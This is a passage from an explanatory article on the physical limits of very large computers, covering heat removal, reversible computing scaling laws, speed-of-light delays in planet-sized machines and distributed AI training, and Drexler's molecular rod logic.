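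No known electronics would survive such heat. In his 1999 review, Sandberg used limits of 600 and 1000 K, because simulated molecular gears begin to fail in that range. Present chips must stay cooler still. The table applies the formula to each of these temperatures and to 320 K (47 °C). It includes quantum-dot logic, a proposed type of circuit that stores bits in the positions of single electrons.

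| Heat source | 320 K | 600 K | 1000 K | 3600 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 100 million W/m³ | 0.02 mm | 0.2 mm | 2 mm | 29 cm |
| Quantum-dot logic, 62,000 W/m³ | 3 cm | 36 cm | 2.8 m | 460 m |
| Brain tissue, 14,300 W/m³ | 12 cm | 1.5 m | 12 m | 2 km |

At close to body temperature, a ball of brain tissue in space could be only slightly larger than a human head.

A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so a machine that can run twice as hot can have 16 times the radius and 4,096 times the volume. But the Landauer limit rises with temperature, and heat also flips more bits. Sandberg's review considers a reversible machine that gives off heat only when it corrects errors. As it warms, thermal errors increase faster than cooling improves, so over most of the usable temperature range a colder machine can be larger. If cosmic rays or faulty programs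 also cause errors at a steady rate, there is a best temperature, below which a little warming lets the machine shed heat faster and adds hardly any errors.

A reversible machine can also be larger if it runs more slowly, because its power density falls with the square of its speed (the adiabatic law). Sandberg's quantum-dot machine, slowed to 3 percent of full speed, gives off a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre, so it can have a thousand times the radius. It then has a billion times the volume and does about 30 million times as much computing in total.

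### Pipes carry the heat but take up room

All these radii assume that heat moves freely from the centre to the surface. If it has to travel through solid material, the centre is hotter than the surface by PR²/6κ, where κ is the material's thermal conductivity. Diamond conducts heat better than almost anything else, at about 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin at room temperature. Even at that conductivity, the centre of the 29-centimetre sphere would be nearly 700 K hotter than its surface, and the centre of the 2-kilometre sphere nearly five million. A large machine therefore needs a coolant that flows through it.

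Pipes take up space that could hold processors, and the outer layers need the most pipes because all the heat from further in has to pass through them. Sandberg describes this with the equation

V′ = 4πR² − PV/X

Here V is the volume of computing material within a distance R of the centre, and X is the heat that one square metre of pipe cross-section can carry, in watts. A thin layer at distance R has an area of 4πR². The material inside it produces PV watts, so pipes occupy PV/X of that area. What remains is V′, the rate at which the computing volume grows with each metre of radius. With a = P/X, the solution is

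V = 4π(a²R² − 2aR + 2 − 2e^(−aR)) / a³

When aR is much smaller than 1, the pipes are thin and computing material fills nearly the whole sphere. When aR is large, pipes fill almost all of the outer layers, the first term dominates, and V is close to 4πR²X/P. The sphere can release heat at a rate of at most X times its surface area, so its computing volume grows only with R².

Sandberg's example is a sphere of one kilometre radius with quantum-dot logic and an X of 100,000 watts per square metre, which makes a about 0.62 per metre. He reports 7.7 million cubic metres of computing material, but the formula gives about 20 million. Using X/P in the formula instead of P/X produces his number. The corrected volume is only half a percent of the sphere. He correctly reports that at 3 percent of full speed, computing material fills 86 percent of the sphere. This slower machine does between five and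 six times as much computing in total as the full-speed one.

His value of X is also low for an ordinary coolant. He took it from the rate at which heat passes from a wall into a fluid, assuming a temperature difference of 1 K. Water that flows at one metre per second and warms up by 10 K carries 42 million watts per square metre of pipe cross-section. Half the pipes must bring cold water in, which leaves 21 million. With that value, the one-kilometre sphere could be 55 percent computing material running at full speed. The R² law still applies, but it takes effect at a larger size. At a radius of 100 kilometres, the share would fall to 1 percent.

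Fewer coolants work for very cold machines, because the heat capacity of materials drops towards zero near absolute zero. Sandberg suggests superfluid helium, which can carry about 1.2 watts per square centimetre along a one-metre pipe whose ends are at 1.9 and 1.8 K. The stream of water in the previous example carries 4,200 watts per square centimetre.

Heat removed from the sphere still has to go somewhere. The water-cooled sphere would release 1.4 × 10^14 watts. To radiate that into space at 320 K, ideal panels that emit from both sides would have to cover about 120,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England.

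### Can a machine fold its surface or spread out?

Adding folds to a machine's surface, like the cooling fins on a motorcycle engine, does not remove the limit. Fins work on a motorcycle because air flows between them and takes the heat away. In a vacuum, much of the heat that leaves one fin lands on the next. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) explains that the limit depends on the machine's convex bounding surface, which is like a film stretched tightly around it. All the heat has to cross this film, however crumpled the surface inside is. If the cooling technology can send only a certain number of watts through each square metre, the film's area limits how much heat the machine can shed.

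Designers can add surface area by attaching radiators that stick out. Sandberg points out that a sphere is the worst shape for shedding heat because it has the least surface for its volume. He suggests that a planet-sized computer could have a ring of large radiator sails in orbit, with pipes down to the ground. Such radiators have to grow faster than the machine they cool. If the heat grows with R³, where R is the radius of the machine's core, the width of a flat radiator has to grow with R^1.5, so a core 100 times wider needs a radiator 1,000 times wider.

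If the processors stay together in the core, only the coolant has to travel the extra distance, so signals between processors are not delayed. But the heat must still leave the core through pipes, where the R² law limits its flow. Avoiding this limit requires spreading out the processors themselves. A cube of hardware one kilometre wide, rebuilt as a sheet one metre thick, would have enough surface for every part but would be 32 kilometres wide. Light would take 105 microseconds to cross it instead of 3.3.

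For some tasks, the longer delay does not matter. *Reversibility for Efficient Computing* (Frank, 1999) gives the example of a brute-force search, in which each processor tests its own candidates without needing results from the others. Such a machine can spread out until every processor has its own surface, and then its total speed grows in proportion to its hardware. Surface area limits compact machines, and a machine has to be compact when its parts depend on each other's results.

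### The r² and r^5/2 laws

An irreversible computer gives off at least a fixed amount of heat, e, in each operation. If the machine can remove at most F watts through each square metre of its bounding surface A, it can perform at most FA/e operations per second. For a sphere of radius r, this limit grows with r², so the processors might as well sit in a thin outer shell, and idle memory can fill the interior.

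In a reversible computer, an operation that takes time t gives off heat b/t, where b is a constant of the hardware. N parts then perform N/t operations per second and give off Nb/t² watts. The surface can remove FA watts, so the shortest possible time per operation is

t = √(Nb / FA)

and the total speed is

N/t = √(NFA / b)

The number of parts N is proportional to the volume V, so the total speed grows as √(AV), where A is the surface area. For a sphere of radius r, A grows as r² and V as r³, so the total speed grows as r^(5/2). The speed of each part, 1/t, falls as r^(-1/2).

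If a small sphere whose surface can just cool all of its parts at full speed is made 100 times wider, it has a million times as many parts but only 10,000 times the surface. An irreversible machine of that size can run only one part in a hundred at full speed, so it does 10,000 times as much computing as the small sphere. A reversible machine can run every part at a tenth of full speed. Each operation then gives off a tenth of the heat, so each part gives off a hundredth of the power, and the total heat output is 10,000 times the original, which the larger surface can just remove. The reversible machine therefore does 100,000 times as much computing as the small sphere.

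| Radius | Parts | Surface and irreversible speed | Reversible speed | Speed of each reversible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10^6 | 10^4 | 10^5 | 1/10 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^8 | 10^10 | 1/100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^18 | 10^12 | 10^15 | 1/1,000 |

If the first sphere has a radius of one centimetre, the last has a radius of ten kilometres, and at that size reversible computing outperforms irreversible computing by a factor of a thousand.

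Frank derived this result for hardware that follows the adiabatic law, and left open whether some other machine might do better. Earley's 2022 proof of that law mostly settled the question. In theory, a quantum machine that checked itself for errors extremely often could reach the same total by running fewer parts at full speed instead of slowing them all down. It would need to keep its parts thermally isolated from one another or check the entire machine as a single unit, and Earley considers both unlikely.

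*Engines of Parsimony* also works out an example for a computer made of molecules such as DNA. Each molecule steps forwards and backwards through its program at random, and a small supply of energy makes forward steps more common. The *bias* is the surplus of forward steps over backward steps, as a share of all steps. The example is a sphere with a radius of one metre, filled with particles 10 nanometres wide that each take one step per second. If the sphere loses 500 watts per square metre of surface, the bias can reach about 0.4. The computer then makes nearly 2 × 10^24 net forward steps per second on 6.3 kilowatts.

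Each useful step then gives off roughly 0.9 kT, slightly more than the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. At this size, an ideal irreversible machine that erased one bit per step would do as well, although real irreversible devices will probably need at least 40 kT. At a radius of 100 metres, the bias falls to 0.04 and the heat per useful step falls to 0.09 kT, which is less than any machine that erases a bit at every step can achieve at the same temperature.

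### What weakens the reversible advantage

The r^5/2 law counts operations and assumes that the parts work independently. Frank also examined tasks in which neighbouring processors must exchange results after every step, such as simulating a block of material. In a cube of processors with N along each side, spaced a distance d apart, heat flows out along columns of N processors, each with a cross-section of d². Wider spacing gives the heat more room but makes signals take longer, so in the best design the time per step is proportional to d.

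In a cube of irreversible processors, with N along each edge and a spacing of d, each column produces heat in proportion to N/d. That heat has to escape through an area proportional to d², so the spacing and the time per step grow with the cube root of N. In a reversible machine, the heat is proportional to N/d², so they grow with the fourth root. For N = 4,096, or almost 70 billion processors in all, the growth factors are 16 and 8, which makes the reversible machine only twice as fast, apart from differences in the hardware. Frank found that even for the communication pattern that most favours reversible computing, its advantage grows with only the eighteenth root of the number of processors, so a machine with 10^18 processors would gain a factor of ten.

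Communication is harder in molecular computers. In the second part of *Engines of Parsimony*, Earley shows that keeping separate parts in step takes energy. This hardly matters in an irreversible machine, which uses so much energy anyway, but a nearly reversible machine has little to spare. Two molecules that wander back and forth through their programs take a long time to reach the right states to exchange a message, and longer still as the bias falls. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) concludes that communication tends to "freeze" out as such a machine grows. In the worst case, the machine's speed drops back to the r² law.

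Errors inside the machine also eventually make surface area the limit. Thermal errors and radioactive decay occur throughout the volume, and correcting them produces heat even if the machine computes nothing. Interference from outside enters through the surface, so it grows no faster than the cooling does. For example, a memory with 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre and an energy barrier of 48 kT gives off at least 3 nanowatts per cubic centimetre through its thermal errors. A sphere of this memory that radiates at 300 K would reach its size limit at a radius of just under 500 kilometres. Higher barriers would raise that limit enormously, so internal errors are a reason to build more stable parts but hardly limit machines of ordinary size.

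The size at which a reversible computer outperforms a conventional one depends on the hardware. In *Ultimate Theoretical Models of Nanocomputers*, Frank (1997) calculated that a few hundred layers of reversible circuits, built with the technology of the time, could outperform any conventional machine. With molecular parts, a computer a few micrometres wide would be large enough. Two years later, he estimated in his thesis that a silicon machine large enough to benefit would cost billions of dollars, which he called economically infeasible.

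### Chips, racks and data centres in orbit

Surface area already limits computers at the size of a fingernail. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, draws up to 700 watts and has about 8 square centimetres of silicon. If nearly all the heat comes from the silicon, each square centimetre gives off about 86 watts. To radiate that much heat from one face, the chip would have to be at almost 2000 K. Instead, a metal plate and a flow of air or water keep it below 100 °C.

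This is also why chipmakers cannot simply stack processors. Ten layers at full speed would send ten times as much heat through the same face. If one layer already uses all the available cooling, 100 ordinary layers can do no more computing than that one. By the adiabatic law, 100 reversible layers could each run at a tenth of the speed and do ten times as much computing in total.

A rack, the cabinet that holds a data centre's computers, has the same problem. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 puts 72 AI processors in a rack of about 1.5 cubic metres and draws roughly 120 kilowatts. That is 80,000 watts per cubic metre, more than five times the power density of a human brain. At 320 K, the outside of the cabinet could radiate only about 5 kilowatts. Removing all the heat with air that warms by 10 K would take about 10 cubic metres of air per second. Water that warms by the same amount can remove it at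 less than 3 litres per second, so racks this dense use liquid cooling.

On the ground, cooling water passes its heat to the outside air. A data centre in orbit can lose heat only by radiation. At 320 K, an ideal panel that radiates from both sides emits 1,190 watts per square metre, so shedding a gigawatt of heat takes 0.84 square kilometres of panels, or 1.09 square kilometres at 300 K. Real panels have to be larger because they are not perfectly black and because they absorb some heat from the Earth and the Sun. Sandberg notes that a reflector can block the sunlight, so that the panels face only the cold background of space.

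The solar panels on such a station can take up more area than the radiators. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels with an efficiency of 20 percent would cover 3.7 square kilometres per gigawatt, more than four times the area of ideal radiators. Starcloud, an American company, has proposed a five-gigawatt station with solar and cooling panels measuring about four kilometres by four. Ideal radiators at 320 K would cover 4.2 square kilometres, about a quarter of that area. The laws of physics allow a structure of this size, but it would be far larger than anything people have assembled in space.

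Google's Project Suncatcher, announced in 2025, spreads the processors out instead. One of its designs has 81 satellites flying in a cluster two kilometres across and exchanging data by laser. Each satellite would have its own solar panels and radiators, so no pipe would have to carry heat between satellites. Light takes 6.7 microseconds to cross the cluster, during which a 2-gigahertz processor goes through more than 13,000 clock cycles.

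## How large can a machine be and still act as one?

Good cooling would let a machine grow very large, but its parts also have to exchange information, and no signal travels faster than light. The larger the machine and the faster its parts, the more steps each part completes before a signal can arrive from the far side. Sandberg counts these steps by dividing the time a signal takes to cross the machine by the time a part takes to complete one step. The table gives his values for four systems and adds one for a machine with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, slightly smaller than the Earth, whose parts take a nanosecond per step.

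| System | Crossing time / step time |
|---|---|
| Microprocessor (1999) | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Drexler's mechanical nanocomputer | 0.01 |
| Human brain | about 1 |
| The Internet | about 3 |
| Planet-sized machine, nanosecond steps (arithmetic) | 4 × 10^7 |

His later essay, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, gives a value of 0.3 for a chip, assuming signals cross it at a tenth of the speed of light.

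The ratio depends heavily on what counts as a step. The value for the Internet corresponds to a step of about a millisecond, but the computers on it run at a billion or more clock cycles per second. If a step is a one-nanosecond cycle, a delay of a tenth of a second between continents gives a ratio of 100 million. The relevant step is how long the parts can work before they need each other's results.

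### How far apart can the parts be?

If a signal has to cross a sphere within one step of time t, the sphere's radius can be at most tc/2, where c is the speed of light.

| Time per step | Largest radius |
|---|---|
| 1 femtosecond (10^-15 s) | 0.15 micrometres |
| 1 picosecond (10^-12 s) | 0.15 millimetres |
| 1 nanosecond (10^-9 s) | 15 centimetres |
| 1 microsecond (10^-6 s) | 150 metres |
| 1 millisecond | 150 kilometres |
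| 0.04 seconds | 6,000 kilometres |

Parts of a machine can work in step only if they are within the distance a signal can travel in one cycle. That distance halves if a part has to send a request and wait for the answer, and it shrinks further in wires and fibres, where signals travel more slowly than light in a vacuum. Parts that work in step on a nanosecond cycle therefore have to be within centimetres of each other. A planet-sized machine can act as a whole about 25 times a second.

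That is still faster than a human mind acts as a whole. Sandberg calculates that a mind like ours, running at normal speed, could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays from the speed of light slowed it down. A mind running a million times faster would have to fit into 30 metres.

The speed of light also limits the individual parts. An element of size r cannot complete a cycle faster than light crosses it, so it runs at most c/r cycles per second. About 1/r³ elements fit into a unit of volume, which allows a total of c/r⁴ cycles per second per unit of volume. Halving r raises this limit sixteenfold, unless heat or noise imposes a lower one.

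### One agent or many?

A machine can be larger than these radii if its parts do not all have to work in step. Sandberg suggests a hierarchy in which small groups synchronise internally and exchange results with other groups less often. Blocks with a radius of 15 centimetres could run on nanosecond cycles, the blocks in a building could compare results every microsecond, and a planet-sized machine could coordinate its overall plans every 0.04 seconds.

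Sandberg thinks such a machine could still have a single mind, and cites the human brain as evidence. People feel they consciously started actions that faster, low-level parts of the brain began several hundred milliseconds before they were aware of them. They experience themselves as one mind despite these delays, and so do patients after surgeons cut the main bundle of fibres between the brain's two halves. He conjectures that a hierarchy with more levels could support much larger minds in the same way.

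The opposing view is that a machine whose top level runs this slowly is a society. A block that takes a step every nanosecond takes 40 million steps while a signal crosses the planet. Human nerve cells, at a step every millisecond, need 11 hours to take that many, so the block is like a person who hears from distant colleagues about twice a day. People who communicate this rarely can belong to one organisation, but nobody would call them one mind.

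Slowing a machine down to reduce heat can make it less unified. Sandberg's quantum-dot machine can be 1,000 times wider at 3 percent of full speed, but each synchronised group can be only about 32 times wider, so the machine contains about 32,000 times as many groups. When a reader asked what a planet-sized computer would be, Sandberg allowed that it could be either a single gigantic intellect or a society of minds.

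The brain is good evidence that a whole can direct parts a few hundred times faster than itself, but it provides little evidence about a factor of 40 million. Delay only limits how often the parts can revise a shared plan, though, and they could follow the same plan for a long time without communicating. Whether they remain one agent depends more on how much they diverge in the meantime. Parts that only execute instructions would hardly diverge, while parts that learn from their own experience might develop different goals.

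### Wires and weight

Long connections also take up space. The number of processors in a machine of radius r grows as r³. If each processor has a fixed number of links to distant parts of the machine, the number of links also grows as r³ and their average length grows as r, so their total volume grows as r⁴. A machine ten times wider therefore needs ten times as much wire per processor, and at some size the wires take up most of the room. If every processor had a direct link to every other, the volume of wire would grow as r⁷.

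Gravity sets a separate limit for a solid machine. The pressure at the centre of a uniform sphere is 2πGρ²R²/3, where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density and R the radius. Sandberg estimates that diamond collapses when pushing two neighbouring atoms together takes as much work as the energy of their bond. With a bond energy of 6 × 10^-19 joules and a bond length of 1.54 × 10^-10 metres, this happens at a pressure of

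(6 × 10^-19) / (1.54 × 10^-10)³ ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 pascals

A solid diamond sphere reaches that pressure at a radius of about 9,760 kilometres, one and a half times the Earth's. This estimate is rough, but stronger materials would not change it much, because all chemical bonds have similar energies.

A less dense structure can be larger. Halving the density doubles the possible radius and quadruples the mass, though signals take twice as long to cross the machine. Sandberg also considers spinning the machine, supporting it with circulating streams of magnetic pellets, and giving its parts electric charges that repel each other. He sees no physical limit to the size of a well-balanced structure, but each of these methods makes the machine harder to run. A charged machine, for example, would attract oppositely charged particles from space.

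### Zeus, a planet-sized computer

Sandberg's design "Zeus" stays just inside the gravity limit. It is a sphere of diamond-like material with a radius of 9,000 kilometres and a mass of 10^25 kilograms, 1.8 times the Earth's. A shield around it keeps out radiation and holds the radiators, and fusion reactors outside the shield supply the power.

The machine consists of nodes that process or store data, and each step takes a picosecond. Every node is 0.3 millimetres wide, the distance light travels in that time. Each node has 100 links, and on average 99 go to nearby nodes and one goes to a distant node. Such a *small-world network* needs few long links for a message to get from any node to any other through a few intermediate nodes.

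Even so, the links take up nearly all the space. Each long link connects two nodes, so there is half a link per node. These links average 12,000 kilometres in length and have a cross-section of 10^-14 square metres, a tenth of a micrometre on each side. Half a link fills 6 × 10^-8 cubic metres, about 2,200 times the volume of a node. Sandberg therefore places the nodes in a layer 1,350 metres thick at the surface, like the cortex of a brain, and fills the interior with links. This layout uses space well and keeps the heat near the surface. The links may need more room, because they are narrower than a wavelength of visible light.

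His total of 5 × 10^37 nodes is too large for this layout. The layer has a volume of 1.4 × 10^18 cubic metres and each node takes up 2.7 × 10^-11 cubic metres, so only about 5 × 10^28 fit. Even the entire sphere, packed with nodes and no links, would hold only about 10^32. The thickness of the layer does not depend on the number of nodes, so it stays the same, but several of his other figures change. The right-hand column of the table is calculated from his own volumes, and the memory figure also assumes his density of 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre.

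| Zeus | Sandberg's figures | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 5 × 10^37 | 5 × 10^28 |
| Links | 2.5 × 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^30 |
| Steps per second, one processor per node | 10^49 | 5 × 10^40 |
| Bits, if every node is memory | 10^47 | 7 × 10^45 |
| Erasures per node per second | 0.000005 (implied) | 5,000 |

Zeus runs at 4 K and can radiate about 10^10 watts after subtracting the heat it absorbs from the 3 K background of space. At the Landauer limit, that is enough to erase 2.6 × 10^32 bits per second. With the smaller number of nodes, each node takes 10^12 steps per second but can erase only about 5,000 bits in that time, or one bit per 200 million steps, so nearly all of Zeus's computing would have to be reversible.

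Sandberg's energy budget for Zeus leaves out the heat from running the reversible logic. His figure for quantum-dot logic at full speed is 62,000 watts per cubic metre, at which the layer would release about 8 × 10^22 watts. It would have to run roughly three million times more slowly, by the adiabatic law, to stay within 10^10 watts. The logic may release less heat at 4 K, but a picosecond per step looks far too optimistic for a machine that cold.

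Communication uses energy too. A signal needs at least about kT of energy per bit, where T is the noise temperature of the link. If the receivers turned all of that energy into heat at 4 K, the whole budget would allow each link only about 70 bits per second (this is again arithmetic, using the smaller number of links). Sandberg expects the links to have much less noise and the machine to recover most of the signal energy.

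Light takes 0.06 seconds to cross Zeus, so Zeus could act as a whole about 17 times a second. If each step takes a picosecond, a typical message between distant nodes would arrive after 4 × 10^10 steps.

### Signal delay in AI training

Training large language models already requires many processors to act as one. The computer runs a batch of text through the model, works out how to adjust the weights, and adjusts them before starting the next batch. In most large runs, many copies of the model process different parts of each batch and then combine their results. *Agora* (2026) explains that all copies apply the same update at every step so that their weights do not diverge.

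Because each step needs the result of the previous one, delays limit how many steps fit into a training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by a research group that studies trends in AI, calls this limit the "latency wall". It assumes that every layer of the model involves two large multiplications, performed once forwards and once backwards, and that processors have to exchange results after each. With 120 layers and a delay of 9 microseconds per exchange, a training step takes at least

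4 × 120 × 9 microseconds ≈ 4.3 milliseconds

A three-month run then allows about two billion steps. At 4 million tokens per batch and the usual 20 tokens of training text per weight, that is enough to train a model of roughly 400 trillion weights, which takes 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding processors does not raise this limit, because the waiting alone uses up the three months. Efficiency starts to fall in much smaller runs, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, mainly because memory and network connections cannot move data fast enough.

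Most of this wall comes from engineering. Light travels 2.7 kilometres in 9 microseconds, much further than the length of a data centre, so most of the delay must come from chips, switches and software. Cutting the delay tenfold would allow ten times as many weights and a hundred times as many FLOP, because a model with more weights also has to be trained for longer. But Epoch AI found that delays had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware. In the underlying paper, *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) expect larger gains from bigger batches and from models with fewer, wider layers, if these train well.

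Larger batches also make distance less important. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run on 10 gigawatts, as much power as Zeus uses, spread over 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, each step takes about 4.8 seconds. A signal travels the length of the network in only 24 milliseconds. Combining the sites' results takes roughly 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of the step. Most of that time is spent sending the data, even over connections with 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable.

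Distance matters more when the work between exchanges is short. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026), from the fibre maker Corning, simulates training across two data centres and warns that separations of even tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce efficiency. In a test of reinforcement learning across two data centres, *TensorHub* (2026) found that processors spent 7.8 seconds of a 68-second step waiting for new weights, though the wait was due to limited bandwidth rather than the speed of light.

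Meta's engineers arrange their machines in the kind of hierarchy Sandberg describes. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that delays between processors in different buildings are 30 times as long as within one rack. The engineers keep each copy of the model, which occupies thousands of processors, within a single building, and combine results between copies once per step, about every 20 seconds. At this size, something fails every 18 minutes. If the whole machine runs in lockstep and has to restart each time, it does useful work only 44 percent of the time. Restarting only the affected copy raises this to 80 percent.

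Copies can also work alone for many steps before they combine results, a method called DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes a run over the Internet in which the sites worked separately for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7. The copies diverge while they work separately, which reduces the quality of the result. Using eight sites instead of one is equivalent to losing a third of the computing power, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a central machine.

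*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) measured a similar loss in a run across three supercomputers. Communication added only 6 percent when the sites synchronised every 1,000 steps, but the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for one trained centrally. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The test used one small model, and larger ones may lose less.

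Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) goes further and lets the copies run at different speeds. A central program merges updates once enough copies have sent them, and leaves out the late ones. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year, dividing the chips into 16 groups, each training its own copy, raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 percent. The copies hold different weights at any given moment, but in Google's tests they produced a single model about as good as one trained in lockstep.

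## What did Drexler calculate for molecular computers and factories?

Lloyd calculated upper bounds without designing a machine. Eric Drexler designed particular machines out of diamond and similar materials, with a planned place for every atom, and calculated how fast they would run and how much heat they would give off. If his calculations are right, his results are lower bounds on what known matter permits.

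The work began as his doctoral thesis at MIT, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised. It became the book *Nanosystems* in 1992. According to Open Philanthropy, the book's main claims are that molecular machines could position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, perform more than a million operations per second with each device, and assemble a one-kilogram object in less than three hours. Nobody can yet build such machines.

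### Exploratory engineering

Drexler calls his method *exploratory engineering*. He analyzed molecular machines the way an engineer checks that a bridge will stand, by showing that the design is stronger than it has to be and leaving a wide margin wherever the data are poor. This requires less accuracy than a chemist needs to predict what a molecule will do. For example, where Drexler did not know how much drag a bearing would have, he chose a value he believed was too high. If the design works with that much drag, it will work at least as well with less. He defends this reasoning in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, under headings such as "Confidence despite reduced detail".

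The method also led Drexler to choose a mechanical computer. He expected electronic devices of the same size to be faster, but he wanted a design he could check, and the motion of a stiff rod is much easier to calculate than the behaviour of electrons in a molecular circuit.

MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* compares the situation with the history of computers. Engineers knew about the electrical relay in the 1820s, and the idea of a stored-program mechanical computer followed within a few years. Nobody built a relay computer until about a century later, but an engineer in 1850 could have estimated its speed fairly well.

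A safety margin protects against a wrong number but not against an effect the designer overlooked, so Drexler's lower bounds are only as reliable as his list of things that can go wrong. That list is long, and the first half of the book deals with thermal vibration, friction, and damage from heat, light and radiation.

Thermal vibration is the hardest of these to design around. Drexler writes on the website Nanowerk (2013) that the energy barriers between a machine's intended and unintended states must typically exceed 50 kT. By the formula for stored bits, with 10^12 attempts per second, a part with a barrier of exactly 50 kT slips into the wrong state about once in 160 years. A processor with a million such parts would therefore fail about every hour and a half, so a large machine needs barriers well above 50 kT or some way to correct its errors.

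### Why small machines work faster

A machine of length L whose parts move at speed v completes about v/L strokes per second. If the tip of an arm moves at one metre per second, an arm one metre long completes about one stroke per second, and an arm one micrometre long completes about a million.

This works only if the small arm can withstand the same speed. Its mass is proportional to L³ and its acceleration to v²/L, so the force on its joints is proportional to L²v². The joints' cross-section is proportional to L², so the stress is proportional to v² and does not depend on the arm's size. A material strong enough for a given speed in a large machine is therefore also strong enough in a small one.

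The same rule determines the output. If each stroke moves a load proportional to the arm's mass, a kilogram of micrometre-sized arms moves a million times as much material per second as a single one-kilogram arm of the same proportions.

In a 1986 passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler applied the rule to an assembler arm fifty million times shorter than a human arm. He pointed out that such an arm making a million strokes per second would be as sluggish as a person who moves an arm once a minute.

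Freitas uses an example to show how much the size of a machine's moving parts affects how fast it can build. Scanning probe microscopes are laboratory instruments that can move single atoms, but they have to move relatively large parts to do so. A factory with 100 of them, each placing one atom per second, would need nearly six years to build one medical robot of 18 billion atoms. Three hundred molecular assemblers, each placing a million atoms per second, could together build one every minute.

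Friction limits the gain. Smaller machines have more sliding surface per cubic centimetre, and drag on a molecular bearing grows in proportion to speed. For machines of size L moving at speed v, heat per unit of volume is proportional to v²/L and output to v/L, so heat per kilogram of product is proportional to v. By the same adiabatic law as before, a factory that runs at half speed wastes half as much energy on each product. Drexler could choose low speeds because the strokes are so short. An arm that moves its tip 100 nanometres and back a million times per second travels at only 0.2 metres per second.

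### Rod logic

Drexler's computer calculates with sliding rods that cross at right angles and have small knobs along their sides. An input rod has two positions, which stand for 0 and 1. Only one of these positions puts its knob in the path of a knob on the crossing rod. A spring then pulls on the crossing rod, which slides forward if its path is clear and otherwise stays in place while the spring stretches. The crossing rod's position is the output, and it can block or free other rods.

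A rod that crosses several inputs slides only if none of them blocks it. A designer can build any logic function from this rule. Freitas describes an arrangement in which rods move in three steps to compute a set of functions at once. It could provide much of the control circuitry for a processor running at a gigahertz or more. Simple functions such as AND and OR need only one step if a linkage lets either input push the output without disturbing the other.

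At the end of each cycle, the machine gently reverses the rods' motion, and the springs return most of their energy. This erases no information, so the Landauer limit applies only when the computer overwrites a bit in its registers, which hold intermediate results.

According to Freitas, the design needs about 16 cubic nanometres per gate and 40 per register. A gate would therefore fit in a cube 2.5 nanometres wide, and a piece of solid diamond that size contains about 2,800 atoms. The logic of the Intel 4004, a simple microprocessor from 1971, would take up 36,000 cubic nanometres, which is smaller than many viruses. A million gates would fill a cube 250 nanometres wide.

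A push travels along a rod at the speed of sound, which is about 18 kilometres per second in diamond. It crosses 250 nanometres in 14 picoseconds, which is fast enough for a one-nanosecond clock cycle, though light would cross the same distance thousands of times faster. The ratio of crossing time to cycle time is 0.014, close to the 0.01 that Sandberg gives for Drexler's mechanical computer.

Drexler estimates that a gate switches in about 0.1 nanoseconds and gives off less than 10^-21 joules, which is below the Landauer limit at room temperature. He estimates that a complete computer would execute 10^16 instructions per second per watt, which is 10^-16 joules per instruction. Each instruction uses many gates and overwrites registers, and it gives off as much heat as the Landauer minimum for about 35,000 bit erasures. Forethought puts present hardware at 10^13 FLOP per joule, so rod logic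 would be about a thousand times more efficient if one instruction performs one FLOP.

In rod logic, most of the moving contacts are surfaces that slide past each other. *Mechanical Computing Systems Using Only Links and Rotary Joints* (Merkle, Freitas and colleagues, 2018) proposes a computer without sliding contacts, made only of stiff bars and the pivots that connect them. The bars and pivots form two kinds of device. A *lock* joins two bars so that either can move, but once one has moved the other cannot. A *balance* is like a seesaw that a third bar pushes at its centre. If a lock holds one end, the other end moves. A stored bit can therefore determine which of two bars moves next, and enough of these switches make a complete computer.

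Nobody has built this computer at any scale, but Merkle and colleagues suggest that it might be simple enough to make with present methods for building microscopic machines. Engineers could then test the logic long before they can make the molecular version. The rotating molecular logic that dissipated far less energy than the Landauer limit in simulations uses these joints, though it ran at only a tenth of the clock rate that Drexler assumed.

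### A cubic centimetre of processors

At 10^16 instructions per joule, a processor that executes a billion instructions per second needs about 100 nanowatts. But the processors are so small that a cubic centimetre completely filled with their gates would hold 6 × 10^13 processors and give off six million watts.

Drexler calculated that a cooling system could remove about 100,000 watts, as much heat as forty electric kettles produce, from a cubic centimetre of hardware at 0 °C. That much cooling would support 10^12 processors, which together would execute 10^21 instructions per second. Their gates would occupy less than 2 percent of the space, so heat would limit the machine long before it ran out of room for logic. The remaining space could hold registers, memory and pipes.

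The cooling pipes in *Nanosystems* branch like blood vessels, from wide channels at the surface to fine ones next to the processors. They follow *Murray's law*, by which the cube of a pipe's radius equals the sum of the cubes of its branches' radii. This balances the power needed for pumping against the volume of the fluid. The coolant carries small sealed particles of ice, which absorb a lot of heat as they melt without getting warmer.

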